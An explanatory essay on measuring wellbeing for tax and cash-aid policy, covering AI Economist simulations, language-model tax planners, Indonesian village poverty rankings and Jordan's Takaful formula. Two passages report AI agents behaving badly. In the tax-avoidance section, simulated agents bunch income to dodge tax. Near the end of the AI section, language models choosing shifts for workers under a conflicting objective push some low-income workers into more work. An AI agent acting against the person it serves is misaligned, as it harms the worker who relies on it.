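The formula still uses money to weight utilities, giving more weight to agents with fewer coins. Suppose one agent has 100 coins and has done 40 units of labour, while another has 50 coins and has done no work. Their utilities are 3.7 and 25.1, so the agent with more money is much worse off, yet it gets a weight of 1/3 and the idle agent gets 2/3. Another option that Zheng and colleagues list counts only the poorest agent's utility, but it also identifies that agent by coins. A plain sum of utilities would avoid the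 problem, but it would give no priority to anyone who is badly off. Since the program computes every agent's utility, the designers could have based the priority on utility itself.

Every agent in the simulation expends the same labour for the same action, and none has special needs. If one agent had a disability that doubled the labour each action required, and it still took the same actions, the coin-only reward would not change. The alternative reward would reflect the agent's lower utility but give that agent no extra weight.

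The choice of reward mattered more in some economies than in others. Zheng and colleagues found that the two rewards led to similar tax schedules in the economy with four agents. This may be because the agents ranked in the same order by coins as by utility, at least without taxes. The most skilled agent earned the most and had the highest utility, even though it also worked the most. Income is a fairly safe proxy for utility when the two rankings match.

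With ten agents, the schedules followed different patterns for incomes between 9 and 160 coins, and rates were lower overall when the planner was rewarded for equality times productivity. Lower rates would fit a reward that makes no deduction for extra effort, but Zheng and colleagues think the economies are too complex to explain any schedule intuitively.

The choice of reward also changed the ranking of a simplified US federal income tax and the Saez tax, a formula from economic theory. The Saez tax always did better on the weighted sum of utilities, while the federal tax often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. A government using this simulation to choose between them could therefore favor either one, depending on which reward it treated as social welfare.

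### Gains over the Saez tax

The economist Emmanuel Saez derived the formula in 2001 for a world in which everyone makes one decision about how much to work. The best tax rate at income z is

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z)e(z)).

In this formula, G(z) is the weight the planner gives to people earning more than z, and no longer the Gini index. α(z) describes how incomes are spread around and above z. The elasticity, e(z), measures how strongly earnings respond to the share people keep after tax. The best tax rate is lower when earnings respond more strongly.

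In a one-step economy that satisfied these assumptions, the AI Economist learned nearly the same tax rates as the formula gives. In the four-agent building game, its taxes scored over 12% higher than the Saez tax on equality times productivity and over 8% higher on the weighted sum of utilities. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%, respectively. The 2020 version reported a gain of 16% on equality times productivity.

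Part of the gain came from trade between agents, which the Saez formula ignores. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled agent was in that bracket. That agent built less and bought less wood and stone from the least skilled agents, so they lost income too. Ordinary regression on the simulated incomes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with a value of around 3. If G(z) is 0.4 and α(z) is 2, those elasticities imply tax rates of 26% and 9%. In the 2021 comparison, Zheng and colleagues used the elasticity that worked best for the Saez tax, so a poor estimate does not explain the planner's advantage.

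The larger gain, 12% over Saez's formula, is on the planner's own target of equality times productivity, measured in coin. Saez's formula was designed to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, not the planner's target. The 8% gain is a better guide to how the agents fared because it at least subtracts their labour.

A test with people gives some support to the coin-only reward. Zheng and colleagues recruited US participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a simplified version in groups of four. Trading was off and only building counted as labour. Players earned a cash bonus in proportion to their utility, so labour reduced their pay. The researchers applied a schedule that the planner had learned from simulated agents, after dividing the income thresholds by three because people earned less. It did about as well as the Saez tax on equality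 times productivity, and it beat the Saez tax, the federal tax and no tax on the utility measure weighted by inverse income. A planner trained only on coin therefore improved a measure that includes labour. However, the games lasted five minutes, results varied widely between groups, and some players spent their time blocking others' access to materials.

In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced every observation the AI Economist's planner received with the number 1, and the planner's performance did not change. In this economy, a single well-chosen set of rates seems to do as well as rates that respond to what the agents have and earn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the 8% and 12% gains but cautions that the ranking of tax systems depends on the social welfare function and on which responses to tax the simulation allows.

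Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they did not endorse the tax schedule for the real economy, and in 2021 that conclusions from the simulation were "not meant to be applied to any specific real-world economies". They pointed out that the simulation leaves out many of the choices, costs and opportunities that real people face.

### Earning in bursts to cut tax

The agents also learned to avoid tax. High earners alternated between years of high and low income, which lowered their total tax whenever the top rates were below the middle ones. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. If it earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second, it pays 50 + 10 = 60.

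Zheng and colleagues saw agents bunch their income into particular years under both the AI Economist's taxes and the Saez tax. They did not see this under the federal schedule, where rates rise with income, so bunching increases the total tax. Nobody had programmed the behaviour. It is a clear example of Goodhart's law because once tax depends on annual income, agents change when they earn, and a single year's income no longer reflects what they typically make.

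The planner's reward was less vulnerable to this trick because it uses the coins agents hold after tax, which add up over the whole run. The planner had also trained alongside agents that were learning the trick, so its measured gains already account for the lost revenue. A model fitted to incomes recorded before a tax change would not account for that loss. But agents could avoid tax only through the actions the simulation allowed, which didn't include hiding income, moving abroad or hiring an accountant.

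### What later planners are rewarded for

Several successors to the AI Economist still use a reward or score that combines equality and output. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a new kind of planner in the AI Economist's simulated economy. Labour lowers the agents' utility in that economy, but the paper still measures social welfare as equality times productivity.

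*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates governments that compete for capital. Households gain utility from consumption and lose it from hours worked, but each government's reward is log(Y) × (1 − Gini), where Y is total output and the Gini index covers both income and wealth. Compared with a standard learning algorithm, the paper's method lowered the Gini indices of income and wealth by about 5% and raised output by 4.1%. Neither figure measures the change in hours worked.

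Guo and colleagues took the logarithm of output to keep the numbers stable in training, but the logarithm also changes the balance between output and equality. If output is 1,000,000, a 10% rise increases log(Y), and so the reward, by 0.7%. If the same output is expressed in thousands, as 1,000, a 10% rise increases the reward by 1.4%. This change of unit would double the importance of growth relative to equality.

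Some newer systems use a language model as the planner. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model the incomes and wealth of 50 simulated households, along with recent tax rates and scores for productivity and equality, and asked it to set rates for the society it considered best. This wording allows any idea of a good life, but the data in the prompt are all about money. The researchers then scored the result by multiplying equality of wealth by average wealth. On that score, the language model beat the Saez tax, US federal rates and an untaxed market over ten simulated years. Spending on essential goods reduces a household's wealth, so the score does not directly count consumption or rest.

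In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) let language models test tax policies in a simulated economy, fitted to real household and national data, before choosing one. Simulated GDP was 10.29% higher in an epidemic scenario, and 8.89% higher without the epidemic, than when language models chose directly. GDP does not measure how income is shared or how hard people work to produce it.

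*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead includes utility in the planner's reward. It uses a language model to simulate 100 workers, each with a short biography and a skill level based on US census data. The planner, also a language model, maximises the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income before tax. Labour lowers a worker's utility. In one version, utility also falls by a large fixed amount if the model playing the worker classifies that worker as dissatisfied.

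This comes closer to asking people how they are doing, but it mostly measures their satisfaction with taxes. An entrepreneur earning about $180,000 counted as satisfied after keeping 68% of the next dollar, above the target of 65%, and paying 22% overall, below the limit of 25%. The planner's tax schedule scored 93% higher than actual US rates. In the one worker's record that Karten and colleagues plot, the penalty was large at first and had almost disappeared by the end, so some of that gain may reflect workers approving of their tax rates.

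Dividing by income also makes the weights shrink when everyone gets richer, whereas the AI Economist's weights always add up to 1. Under the AI Economist's utility formula, an untaxed worker with an income of 100 and a labour cost of 10 would have a utility of 33.7 and contribute 33.7/100 = 0.337 to the total. If the same effort earned 200, the worker's utility would almost double to 65.5, but the contribution would fall to 0.327.

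Reporting several measures side by side makes such problems easier to see. *EconGym* (2025), a platform for testing economic policies in simulation, reports output, inequality, labour and welfare separately. In one of its runs, taxes follow real data. In another, the Saez formula sets taxes, a reinforcement learning program runs pensions and a language model acts as the central bank.

| Run | GDP (billions) | Gini index | Average labour | Welfare (millions) |
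|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes from real data | 22.3 | 0.37 | 1,053 | 1.21 |
| Saez taxes, learned pensions, language-model central bank | 30.6 | 0.32 | 1,355 | 1.17 |

The second economy produces 37% more and is more equal, so a planner rewarded for equality times output would receive a much higher reward for it. But its households work 29% more, and its welfare score is 3% lower. Output and equality can therefore both improve while welfare declines. The runs differ in length (72 and 78 simulated years), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labour.

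All these simulations let workers choose their own hours, or at least have a model choose on their behalf in character. Economists have a reason to find that reassuring. When people choose freely, the last hour they work is worth about as much to them in pay as it costs them in effort, so a small change in hours hardly affects their wellbeing. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, examine what happens when an AI agent makes the choice instead, for example by accepting shifts for a delivery driver. They measure the mismatch as

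ξ = U_c(1 − T′) + U_ℓ/θ.

The first term is what the after-tax pay from one more unit of income is worth to the worker. The second, which is negative, is the burden of the labour needed to earn it. If ξ is zero, the worker is working the hours they would have chosen. A negative value means they are working more than that, and a positive value means they are working less.

Zhang and colleagues prove that two economies can have identical incomes and identical responses to tax, but different values of ξ. A tax rise that reduces everyone's hours would then help an overworked population and harm an underemployed one, and a government could not determine from income data alone which it had. Information about how the agents choose could at least put limits on the size of the effect.

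The study also included 4,500 trials in which language models chose among options showing weekly hours, income, unmet needs, fatigue and an overall score. When told to serve the worker faithfully, the models picked the option with the best score in essentially every trial. When given a conflicting objective, Claude still mostly picked the best-scoring option, GLM tended to choose less work, and GPT-mini tended to choose more work, especially for people on low incomes.

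## Indonesian villages that ranked poverty differently from a consumption formula

A real government cannot compute each worker's utility exactly, as the designers of a simulated economy can, but it can ask people which of their neighbours are badly off. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared villagers' answers in 640 Indonesian villages with a proxy means test, which estimates consumption. Where villagers disagree with the test, they may be favouring their friends, they may not know who consumes little, or they may mean something else by poverty. The experiment was designed to separate these explanations.

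Indonesia's national cash programme chose recipients using local leaders' nominations and a proxy means test. The World Bank estimated that in 2005–06, 45% of the money went to households that were not poor and 47% of the poor got none. Amid protests over the lists of recipients, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

### Three ways to choose

The researchers picked one neighbourhood in each village, with 54 households on average, and randomly assigned it to one of three methods for selecting households. Each selected household received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), slightly more than a labourer's daily wage. The researchers set the number of payments per neighbourhood in advance, at about 30% of households overall, so the methods differed only in which households they selected.

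In 209 neighbourhoods, officials went door to door recording 49 indicators of housing, possessions, family make-up, schooling and work. A separate formula for each district used these to predict consumption per person, with an average R² of 0.48. The households with the lowest predicted consumption got the money.

In another 214, residents held a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest households and the other for the best-off. The facilitator then drew cards with households' names in random order and asked how each household compared with those already on the string, until every household had a place. The meetings took 1.7 hours on average.

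The remaining 217 villages used a hybrid method. Residents ranked every household, then officials applied the formula to the lowest-ranked ones. The number of households they assessed was one and a half times the number of payments.

### Errors measured by consumption

A survey firm had already recorded the consumption of 5,756 households across the neighbourhoods. The poverty line was about two dollars a day per person at local prices. The researchers counted an error whenever a household below the line missed the payment or a household above it received it. They also split the households on each side of the line into a poorer and a richer half.

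| Households | Formula | Villagers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Very poor | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Near poor | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Middle | 23% | 30% | 28% |
| Rich | 13% | 16% | 15% |

The villagers' extra errors mostly involved households near the poverty line. Only the gap for the middle group is statistically significant at the 5% level. Average consumption among recipients was almost the same under all three methods. In a simulation of a larger programme paying 100,000 rupiah a month, the share of people below the line fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with either the meetings or the hybrid, a difference that chance could explain. The meetings cost $110 per village, including the value of residents' time, compared with $153 for the formula and $213 for the hybrid.

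Villagers' tiredness may explain some of the extra errors. The cards came up in random order, so the researchers could compare households ranked early with those ranked late. Villagers did slightly better than the formula at the start of a meeting and clearly worse by the end, although the trend falls just short of statistical significance.

### Did local leaders capture the meetings?

To test for favouritism, Alatas and colleagues opened the meetings to everyone in a random half of the neighbourhoods that held them, while in the other half the neighbourhood head invited at most seven people, typically teachers, religious leaders and others used to making village decisions. If leaders were directing money to their friends, the small meetings should have done worse. Attendance was 48% of households at the open meetings and 18% at the small ones, but the error rates differed by less than half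 a percentage point.

Leaders could have dominated the open meetings too, so the researchers also compared both kinds of meeting with the formula. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get the payment when an open meeting chose the recipients than when the formula did. The gap was smaller for the small meetings, but they still didn't favor leaders and their relatives. It also didn't matter much which residents came. Holding meetings in the daytime raised the share of households represented by a woman by 10 percentage points, to 49%, but didn't change the results.

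Villagers' ignorance does not explain the gap well either. Among households with the same formula score, neighbours ranked those that consumed more as better off, so villagers knew something about consumption that the formula missed. Alatas and colleagues accept that villagers may still have lacked some of the information in the formula.

### A different idea of poverty

In a survey before the experiment, people had also ranked some of their neighbours in private and placed themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each method's ranking and these views, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

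| Correlation with | Formula | Villagers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The correlation with consumption fell, while the other three rose. If the meetings had been careless, all four should have fallen. Alatas and colleagues concluded that villagers share a concept of poverty that differs from consumption per person.

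To find out what it contains, they compared households with the same consumption. The next table gives the difference in rank, in percentile points, associated with each trait. A negative number means households with that trait ranked as poorer, and an asterisk marks estimates not significant at the 5% level.

| Trait | Neighbours in private | Households themselves | Formula | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
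| Widowed head | −10.4 | −1.2* | +0.9* | −10.8 |
| Disability | −4.5 | −2.6 | −7.9 | +0.9* |
| Serious illness | −3.8 | −2.8 | +0.7* | −1.8* |
| Head with primary schooling or less | −2.8 | −3.7 | −10.8 | −1.1* |
| Ties to local leaders | +9.2 | +2.5 | +6.2 | +5.1 |

Villagers also ranked large households as better off than small ones with the same consumption per person, presumably because people who live together share costs. They ranked households with more bank savings as richer. Alatas and colleagues think most of these rankings reflect earning power and security. A widow, for example, has less chance of earning more, and a family with well-connected relatives can ask them for help after a bad harvest. Households that spent heavily on tobacco and alcohol were ranked as poorer, so villagers apparently did not punish them for that spending.

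The widows are the clearest example of what a consumption target leaves out. A formula that predicted consumption perfectly would give a widow no priority over a married neighbour who consumed the same amount.

### Fewer complaints

Residents preferred the meetings to the formula. Complaint boxes in each neighbourhood collected an average of 1.7 complaints where the formula chose, 1.1 under the hybrid and 0.6 where villagers chose. Neighbourhood heads reported receiving 4.3, 2.3 and 1.7 complaints respectively. The heads called the method appropriate in 57% of formula neighbourhoods and 94% of those where villagers chose. Residents surveyed in Central Java also wanted fewer changes to the villagers' lists than to the formula's. On average, they would have added 0.9 households to the villagers' lists and 1.5 to the formula's, and removed 0.4 and 1.0 respectively.

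It is less clear that better lists made residents happier. Residents were equally satisfied when only a few invited leaders did the ranking, and their satisfaction did not depend on how closely the list resembled the formula's. Alatas and colleagues suspect that people mainly valued knowing the decision was made locally, although the smaller number of requested changes suggests that they also cared who was on the list.

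A payment of $3 might also be too small to fight over. Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues (2025), in *Community Targeting at Scale*, report a follow-up in which Indonesian villages chose who would join a programme worth almost $1,000 per household over six years. Residents started from the formula's list and could add or remove names. The households they chose consumed about 10% more than those the formula chose, compared with 6% more in the first experiment, but their neighbours again ranked them as poorer. Residents were more satisfied than with the formula. But those who saw the list did not want fewer changes to it, which fits the idea that much of the satisfaction comes from the process.

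During the pandemic, Indonesia gave cash to more than 8 million rural households chosen at village meetings. Sumarto and colleagues found that a household with twice the consumption of another had 38% lower odds of selection, compared with 59% lower in the original experiment. Part of the difference is probably because the programme excluded people already on other benefits, who include many of the poorest. In both follow-ups, villagers favoured widows and people who had been ill over others with the same consumption.

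### Closer to wellbeing, or only more acceptable?

The highest correlation in the experiment, 0.75 with neighbours' private rankings, is weak evidence about wellbeing. It shows that people from the same neighbourhood answered consistently when they ranked the same households from poorest to richest on two occasions. Neighbours also learn from one another, so those who agree may all be repeating one person's impression. In a separate study of 600 Indonesian communities, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues modelled how knowledge of who is poor spreads through social networks.

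Households' ratings of themselves are better evidence, since people know their own circumstances. These ratings correlated at 0.45 with neighbours' rankings and only 0.26 with consumption. Some of that difference comes from errors in the survey's consumption figures, which weaken any correlation with them. Households also rated only how rich or poor they were, not whether they were satisfied, healthy or well fed, so the ratings measure only one part of wellbeing.

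The self-ratings also differ from the villagers' rankings on some traits. Neighbours placed widows about 10 points lower than their consumption implied, while widows placed themselves only about 1 point lower. Widows may have got used to having little, which was Sen's objection to relying on satisfaction. Or their neighbours may think that widows deserve priority even if they are no worse off. People in households with illness or disability rated themselves as poorer, but the meetings made no clear allowance for either. The formula did rank households with a disability as poorer, but the gap was about three times as large as in their own ratings.

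Villagers may also know less about one another than the results suggest. Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2025) tested this in *How much do our neighbors really know?* with 300 families in ten small farming communities in Central Java. Participants ranked ten other families by food spending, by need and by assets, and earned more if their rankings matched survey data. They also ranked the same families from poorest to richest, knowing that some of the poorest would get a dollar. According to Trachtman, in *Are our neighbors really that nosy?*, participants ranked assets more accurately than spending or need, but ranked none of them well. When asked whether a family had recently suffered a setback such as a bad harvest, they said they didn't know in 43% of cases, and their other answers were no more accurate than chance. Their poorest-to-richest rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with their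 asset rankings.

These participants were therefore using much the same kind of information as a proxy means test, mainly land. Widowhood is just as visible and lasting, so villagers could still be giving it extra weight. But the finding weakens the common argument that neighbours can spot recent misfortune that a formula misses. A public meeting might still do better than individuals by pooling what different people know.

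Few studies compare the methods on outcomes such as hunger. *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2018) does so, using an experiment in 318 villages in Niger. The programme paid about $20 a month for two years. In some villages, three committees of five residents each ranked the households, and the programme averaged their rankings. In others, the programme chose households using either a proxy means test or a formula designed to find those at risk of hunger.

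Households chosen by the proxy means test consumed 15% less per person than those the committees chose. The committees' households were mostly no worse off on other measures, which suggests that the committees had not given up accuracy on consumption to find people who were worse off in other ways. Food security, assets and income were similar, and the only hint of greater need among the committees' households was a slightly higher share of severely underweight children. The committees had no clear advantage in matching neighbours' opinions or people's satisfaction with their own basic needs. They were somewhat less likely than the proxy means test to leave out poor households that had suffered several recent shocks, but the programme's early effects on food security were largest among households that the proxy means test chose.

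Niger also lacked the gain in satisfaction seen in Indonesia. Residents were about equally satisfied with every method, and those who received nothing were more willing to see a formula used again than to see committees used again. Given the Indonesian follow-up, high stakes alone can't explain this. Households may have been harder to rank by poverty in Niger, where 85% of those surveyed were below the national poverty line and inequality within the project area was low.

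*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger gap in southern Bangladesh. Community rankings had a correlation of 0.15 with consumption, compared with 0.65 for a proxy means test. The comparison favours the test, because the researchers fitted it to part of the same survey they used to check it, while the community meetings took place eight months later. But the meetings did no better than the test at matching households' own assessments of their wealth. Neighbours' private ratings had a higher correlation with consumption, at 0.32, so the public discussion may have lost information or brought in other priorities. The meetings again favoured widows and widowers.

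Together, the experiments give good evidence that many communities mean something other than consumption when they call a household poor, but much weaker evidence that the people they choose have worse lives than those a consumption formula would choose.

### The case for consumption

A ranking also shows only how households compare within a village, not how they compare with households elsewhere. Suppose five of the ten households in one village are poor and one of the ten in another, and each village gets three payments. Even with perfect rankings, two poor households in the first village get nothing, while two households that aren't poor get paid in the second. A consumption estimate puts all twenty households on one scale, so a programme could send five of the six payments to the first village and one to the second.

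Alatas and colleagues fixed each neighbourhood's quota in advance, which kept this advantage out of their main comparison. When they let the formula use its scores across neighbourhoods, its lead over the villagers grew from 3 percentage points to 6. A national programme that relies on village rankings still needs something like a consumption survey to decide how much each village gets. In cities, even the local ranking may be hard to obtain. Dupas, Fafchamps and Houeix (2024) found that rankings built from neighbours' answers in urban Côte d'Ivoire were often incomplete.

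Local judgement could also carry local prejudice, though the evidence is fairly reassuring for ethnic minorities. Villagers at the Indonesian meetings ranked them 5 points poorer than others with the same consumption, which made them more likely to get the money. Sumarto and colleagues found no significant bias in villages' choices against people from other provinces, and Aiken and colleagues found none against minorities in Bangladesh. These averages could hide a few villages that shut out a family they dislike. In Niger, Premand and Schnitzer found that two of the three committees favoured their own members' households, by 14 and 20 percentage points. Averaging the three rankings cut the advantage to 8 points.

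### Whose concept should count?

An early version of the Indonesian study, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2010), in *Targeting the Poor*, put the disagreement into symbols. The government chooses recipients to maximise

Σ λᵢᵍ uᵢᵍ(c),

where c is consumption, uᵢᵍ is the government's estimate of how well household i lives on it, and λᵢᵍ is the weight the government gives that household. Villagers maximise

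Σ λᵢᶜ uᵢᶜ(c, X),

where X stands for other circumstances, such as earning potential or the number of dependants. The government would really like to use each household's true utility uᵢ in place of its own estimate, but cannot observe it. Villagers' choices could therefore serve the government's own aim better than its formula does.

That argument works only if the two sides differ about u, meaning how well people live. If villagers know a widow is worse off than her consumption suggests, a government that cares about wellbeing should want to use their knowledge. If the two sides differ about λ, villagers think widows should come first, and the government has to decide whether local or national voters should set priorities for money the whole country pays. The meetings produced only a ranking, which doesn't show how much of the disagreement is about u and how much is about λ. The small gap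 in widows' own ratings is some reason to think part of it is about λ.

Alatas and colleagues doubted that the case for consumption was strong enough to overrule villagers, because the choice of method had little effect on poverty and a large effect on satisfaction. That is reasonable for Indonesia, but it depends on a gain in satisfaction that did not appear in Niger. They criticised the hybrid more firmly, since it had the same error rate as the villagers' rankings, cost the most and drew more complaints than the meetings alone. Its final formula check was meant to stop leaders from capturing the process, but they had not done so. They suggested reversing the order, so that the formula draws up a list and villagers add very poor households it has missed. Sumarto and colleagues report a trial of a similar design in 100 villages, where residents could add names but not remove any. It favoured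 poorer households less strongly than the version that let residents do both.

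## Jordan's ranking of households for cash aid

Jordan uses a formula to rank all applicants for cash aid on one national scale, with no input from their neighbours. The government pays those ranked poorest until the money runs out. The National Aid Fund, the state agency for social assistance, launched the programme in 2019 as Takaful, with loans and technical help from the World Bank. It relaunched it in 2022 as the Unified Cash Transfer programme.

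*Automated Neglect* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) is the fullest criticism of the programme. It draws on 70 interviews, 45 of them with people who had applied for Takaful or other support, as well as official documents, replies from the agencies involved, and posts in two Facebook groups. The report is good evidence of how the rules affect applicants, but it is not a statistical audit, so it can't show how many people the programme wrongly leaves out. *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact* (Janz and Nimeh, 2025) later analysed government records on 205,665 households and published the formula's weights, which the Fund had declined to give Human Rights Watch.

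### From application to ranking

The head of a household applies, usually online, and provides identity numbers, informal earnings, living expenses, and electricity and water meter numbers. The National Unified Registry, which draws on databases from 37 government agencies, supplies most of the other information, including vehicles, businesses, formal jobs and pensions.

The Fund then checks basic eligibility. The applicant must be a Jordanian citizen, the head of the household can't work for the public sector or the military, and the household must be below the official poverty line. Eleven filters rule out households with certain signs of wealth, such as two properties, a maid, or a car no more than five years old.

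A proxy means test then estimates the income of the remaining households. The Fund told Human Rights Watch that it uses 57 indicators of income and wealth, covering family size, health, schooling, housing, possessions and region. Two outside researchers who read the government's technical description could not work out what kind of algorithm it was. The table that Janz and Nimeh published suggests something quite ordinary, with 44 weights based on a national household survey from 2017–18. The ranking uses the figure

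X = max(estimated income, declared income) / household size.

In 2022, households qualified if X was 119.2 dinars a month (about $168) or less. Payments started at 40 dinars a month for one person and rose with family size.

Using the higher of the two incomes guards against people who understate their earnings, but it corrects the formula's estimate only when it is too low. Suppose a family of five has 550 dinars, or 110 each. If the formula estimates 650, the family is ranked at 130 each, even if it honestly declares 550. If the formula estimates 450, the declaration raises the figure from 90 to 110. Families whose incomes are hard to estimate will therefore tend to look richer than they are. The ranking rule causes this fault, which would remain even if both measures were right on average. After other exclusions, about one in eight households in Janz and Nimeh's records were ranked by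 declared income. Janz and Nimeh recommend using the estimate alone.

### Spending more than the form allows

Abdelhameed, a father of two, told Human Rights Watch that he earned 250 dinars a month at a coffee shop in Amman. He needed 460, with 140 going to rent and 320 to bills and other living expenses. Some months his siblings abroad helped out. He found that he could submit his application only if he lowered the expenses he reported to match his income, so the application left out the 210 dinars his family was short each month.

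Other applicants, shop workers who help people apply, and a local Fund employee also said that the form rejected expenses higher than income. The Fund disputed this, saying that expenses could exceed income by about 20%. Even under that limit, Abdelhameed could have declared only 300 dinars of expenses, leaving 160 of the missing 210 unreported.

The Fund introduced the limit after an audit found applicants declaring high expenses and no income. It had some reason for suspicion, but a family can cover such a gap with debt, shop credit, money from relatives or the sale of furniture. The form could have asked how the family covered it. Instead, the form rejected the answer, which made the data wrong even when the applicant was honest.

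Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had understated their expenses or inflated their income. One man who had lost his job as a pharmacist's assistant declared 300 dinars that he did not earn. Inflating income is riskier, because the ranking uses the declared income if it is above the estimate. Abdelhameed would have had to claim an income of at least 383 dinars to get expenses of 460 accepted under the 20% limit.

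An accurate record might not have helped him either. The published weights include nothing for a gap between income and expenses, and higher utility bills raise the estimated income. The formula estimates how well a family lives partly from what it spends, whether the money comes from wages or a loan. Accepting accurate answers on the form would not fix this fault in the proxy.

### Cars, shops and electricity bills

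The formula also treats an old car as a sign of higher income. Janz and Nimeh list separate weights for owning a car, the number of cars and the age of the newest one. If the formula predicts the logarithm of spending, as such tests usually do, a ten-year-old car raises estimated income by about 55%, and a twenty-year-old car by nearly 30%. The ten-year-old car would raise the estimate for a family of five from 100 dinars per person to 155, and the family would lose its eligibility.

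Residents of Burbaita, a poor village in the south, told Human Rights Watch that they needed cars to fetch water. One resident, Mariam, said her family sometimes couldn't afford diesel and had to wait by the road for a lift. Her family received Takaful in 2021 and lost it in 2022, and she blamed their car. Neither she nor Human Rights Watch could confirm this, because rejected applicants learn only that they are "not among the poorest". The Fund replied that about a quarter of recipients owned cars and that an older car would not exclude anyone by itself.

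The main fault is the use of car ownership as a proxy for spending. Car owners may well spend more on average across Jordan, but the published formula gives a car the same weight in a village without easy access to water as in central Amman. Some cases also involve bad data, such as one man's records, which still showed a car he had transferred to someone else 15 days earlier. A separate eligibility rule automatically excludes anyone with a car up to five years old, however low their estimated income.

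People have adapted to these rules, as Goodhart's law predicts. An activist in Burbaita said he had six or seven cars registered in his name to help neighbours qualify.

The Fund excludes any household that owns a business with capital of 3,000 dinars or more, and adds the value of smaller businesses to the household's income. Human Rights Watch interviewed a tailor who had borrowed 12,000 dinars to keep his shop going and believed he had lost his aid because he owned it. A rule based on capital counts a business as wealth even if its owner owes more than it is worth. Subtracting debts would give a better measure, but the Fund would have to verify them.

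Higher electricity and water use also raises a household's estimated income. But almost 75% of the low- and middle-income households in a 2020 study of Amman lived in poorly insulated flats, which cost more to heat, and old appliances use more power. Most of the people who discussed their electricity use with Human Rights Watch consumed 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a median of 300. The error is larger for people in bad housing, which is a fault in the proxy itself. The data are also unreliable because some tenants share a meter or pay their landlord for electricity.

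The published weights also conflict with one of the Fund's explanations. The Fund told Human Rights Watch that households headed by women were more likely to qualify, other things being equal. In Janz and Nimeh's table, having a female head adds 0.12 to a household's estimate, and her being a widow subtracts only 0.06. If the weights simply add up, a widow's estimated income is about 7% higher than that of a comparable household headed by a man. The Indonesian villagers ranked widows as far poorer than their consumption implied. The Fund may have since changed its weights, and many poor households headed by women receive aid through another programme.

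### Families counted as one person

Unlike Jordanian men with foreign wives, Jordanian women with foreign husbands mostly cannot pass their citizenship on to their spouses or children. The Fund counts only Jordanian members in a household's size, so it treats most of these women's families as one-person households.

One Jordanian woman who spoke to Human Rights Watch had an Egyptian husband, four children and a household income of 300 dinars. Counting all six people, the income per person is 50 dinars, far below the cut-off, but counting only her, it is 300 dinars, two and a half times the cut-off. The Fund rejected her three times after the programme stopped admitting non-Jordanian family members. If such a family qualified, it would get the minimum payment of 40 dinars.

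The fault is entirely in the rule, because dividing even a perfect estimate of the family's income by one would produce the wrong figure. The Fund pointed out that the Zakat Fund, an Islamic charity programme, accepts people without a national ID. Human Rights Watch replied that the programme reaches few of those who need help and usually pays little.

### Exclusion by formula and by budget

More than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022, so even a perfect measure of wellbeing would have left at least 280,000 of them without aid. The formula only determines which households get the places that the budget allows. A rejected family gets the same message whether the formula ranked it wrongly or ranked it correctly, just below the last place the Fund could pay for.

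The Fund's budget affects who receives aid, separately from how households are ranked. Janz and Nimeh report that the Fund originally planned to accept households with up to 123 dinars per person, but lowered the limit to 119.2, partly because it lacked money. A household at 121 dinars no longer qualified, although neither its circumstances nor its estimated income had changed. More money would let the Fund accept such households, but it would not correct errors in the ranking.

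In its reply to Human Rights Watch, the World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes. A World Bank article cites 2021 estimates that it reduced poverty by 1.4 percentage points and inequality by 0.7 points. The official poverty rate was 15.7% in 2018, so the effect is equivalent to lifting about one in eleven poor people above the poverty line. This is a real gain for a programme with small payments, but Jordan measures poverty by consumption, so the estimate covers only that part of wellbeing.

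The Bank also estimates that the Fund's cash programmes covered 62% of the poor in 2021. Human Rights Watch cites an International Labour Organization finding that Jordan's social assistance reached less than a third of the officially poor. Emergency payments during the pandemic may explain part of the difference. Both figures reflect the budget, the eligibility rules and people who never applied, as well as the formula, so neither is the formula's error rate.

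The programme has grown since then. The Jordan Times reports that in 2025 it paid about 18.3 million dinars a month to 198,868 households with just over a million members, an average of 92 dinars per household or 18 per person. The Fund's two monthly programmes together paid 248,912 households. Khaberni's *250 ألف أسرة أردنية تتلقى معونات شهرية من صندوق المعونة الوطنية* (2026) puts the total at about 250,000 for November 2026. Ammon News' *2,778 families exit National Aid support after members secure jobs, Ministry says* (2026) reports that 2,778 families, about 1% of the current total, had left the Fund's support after members found lasting work.

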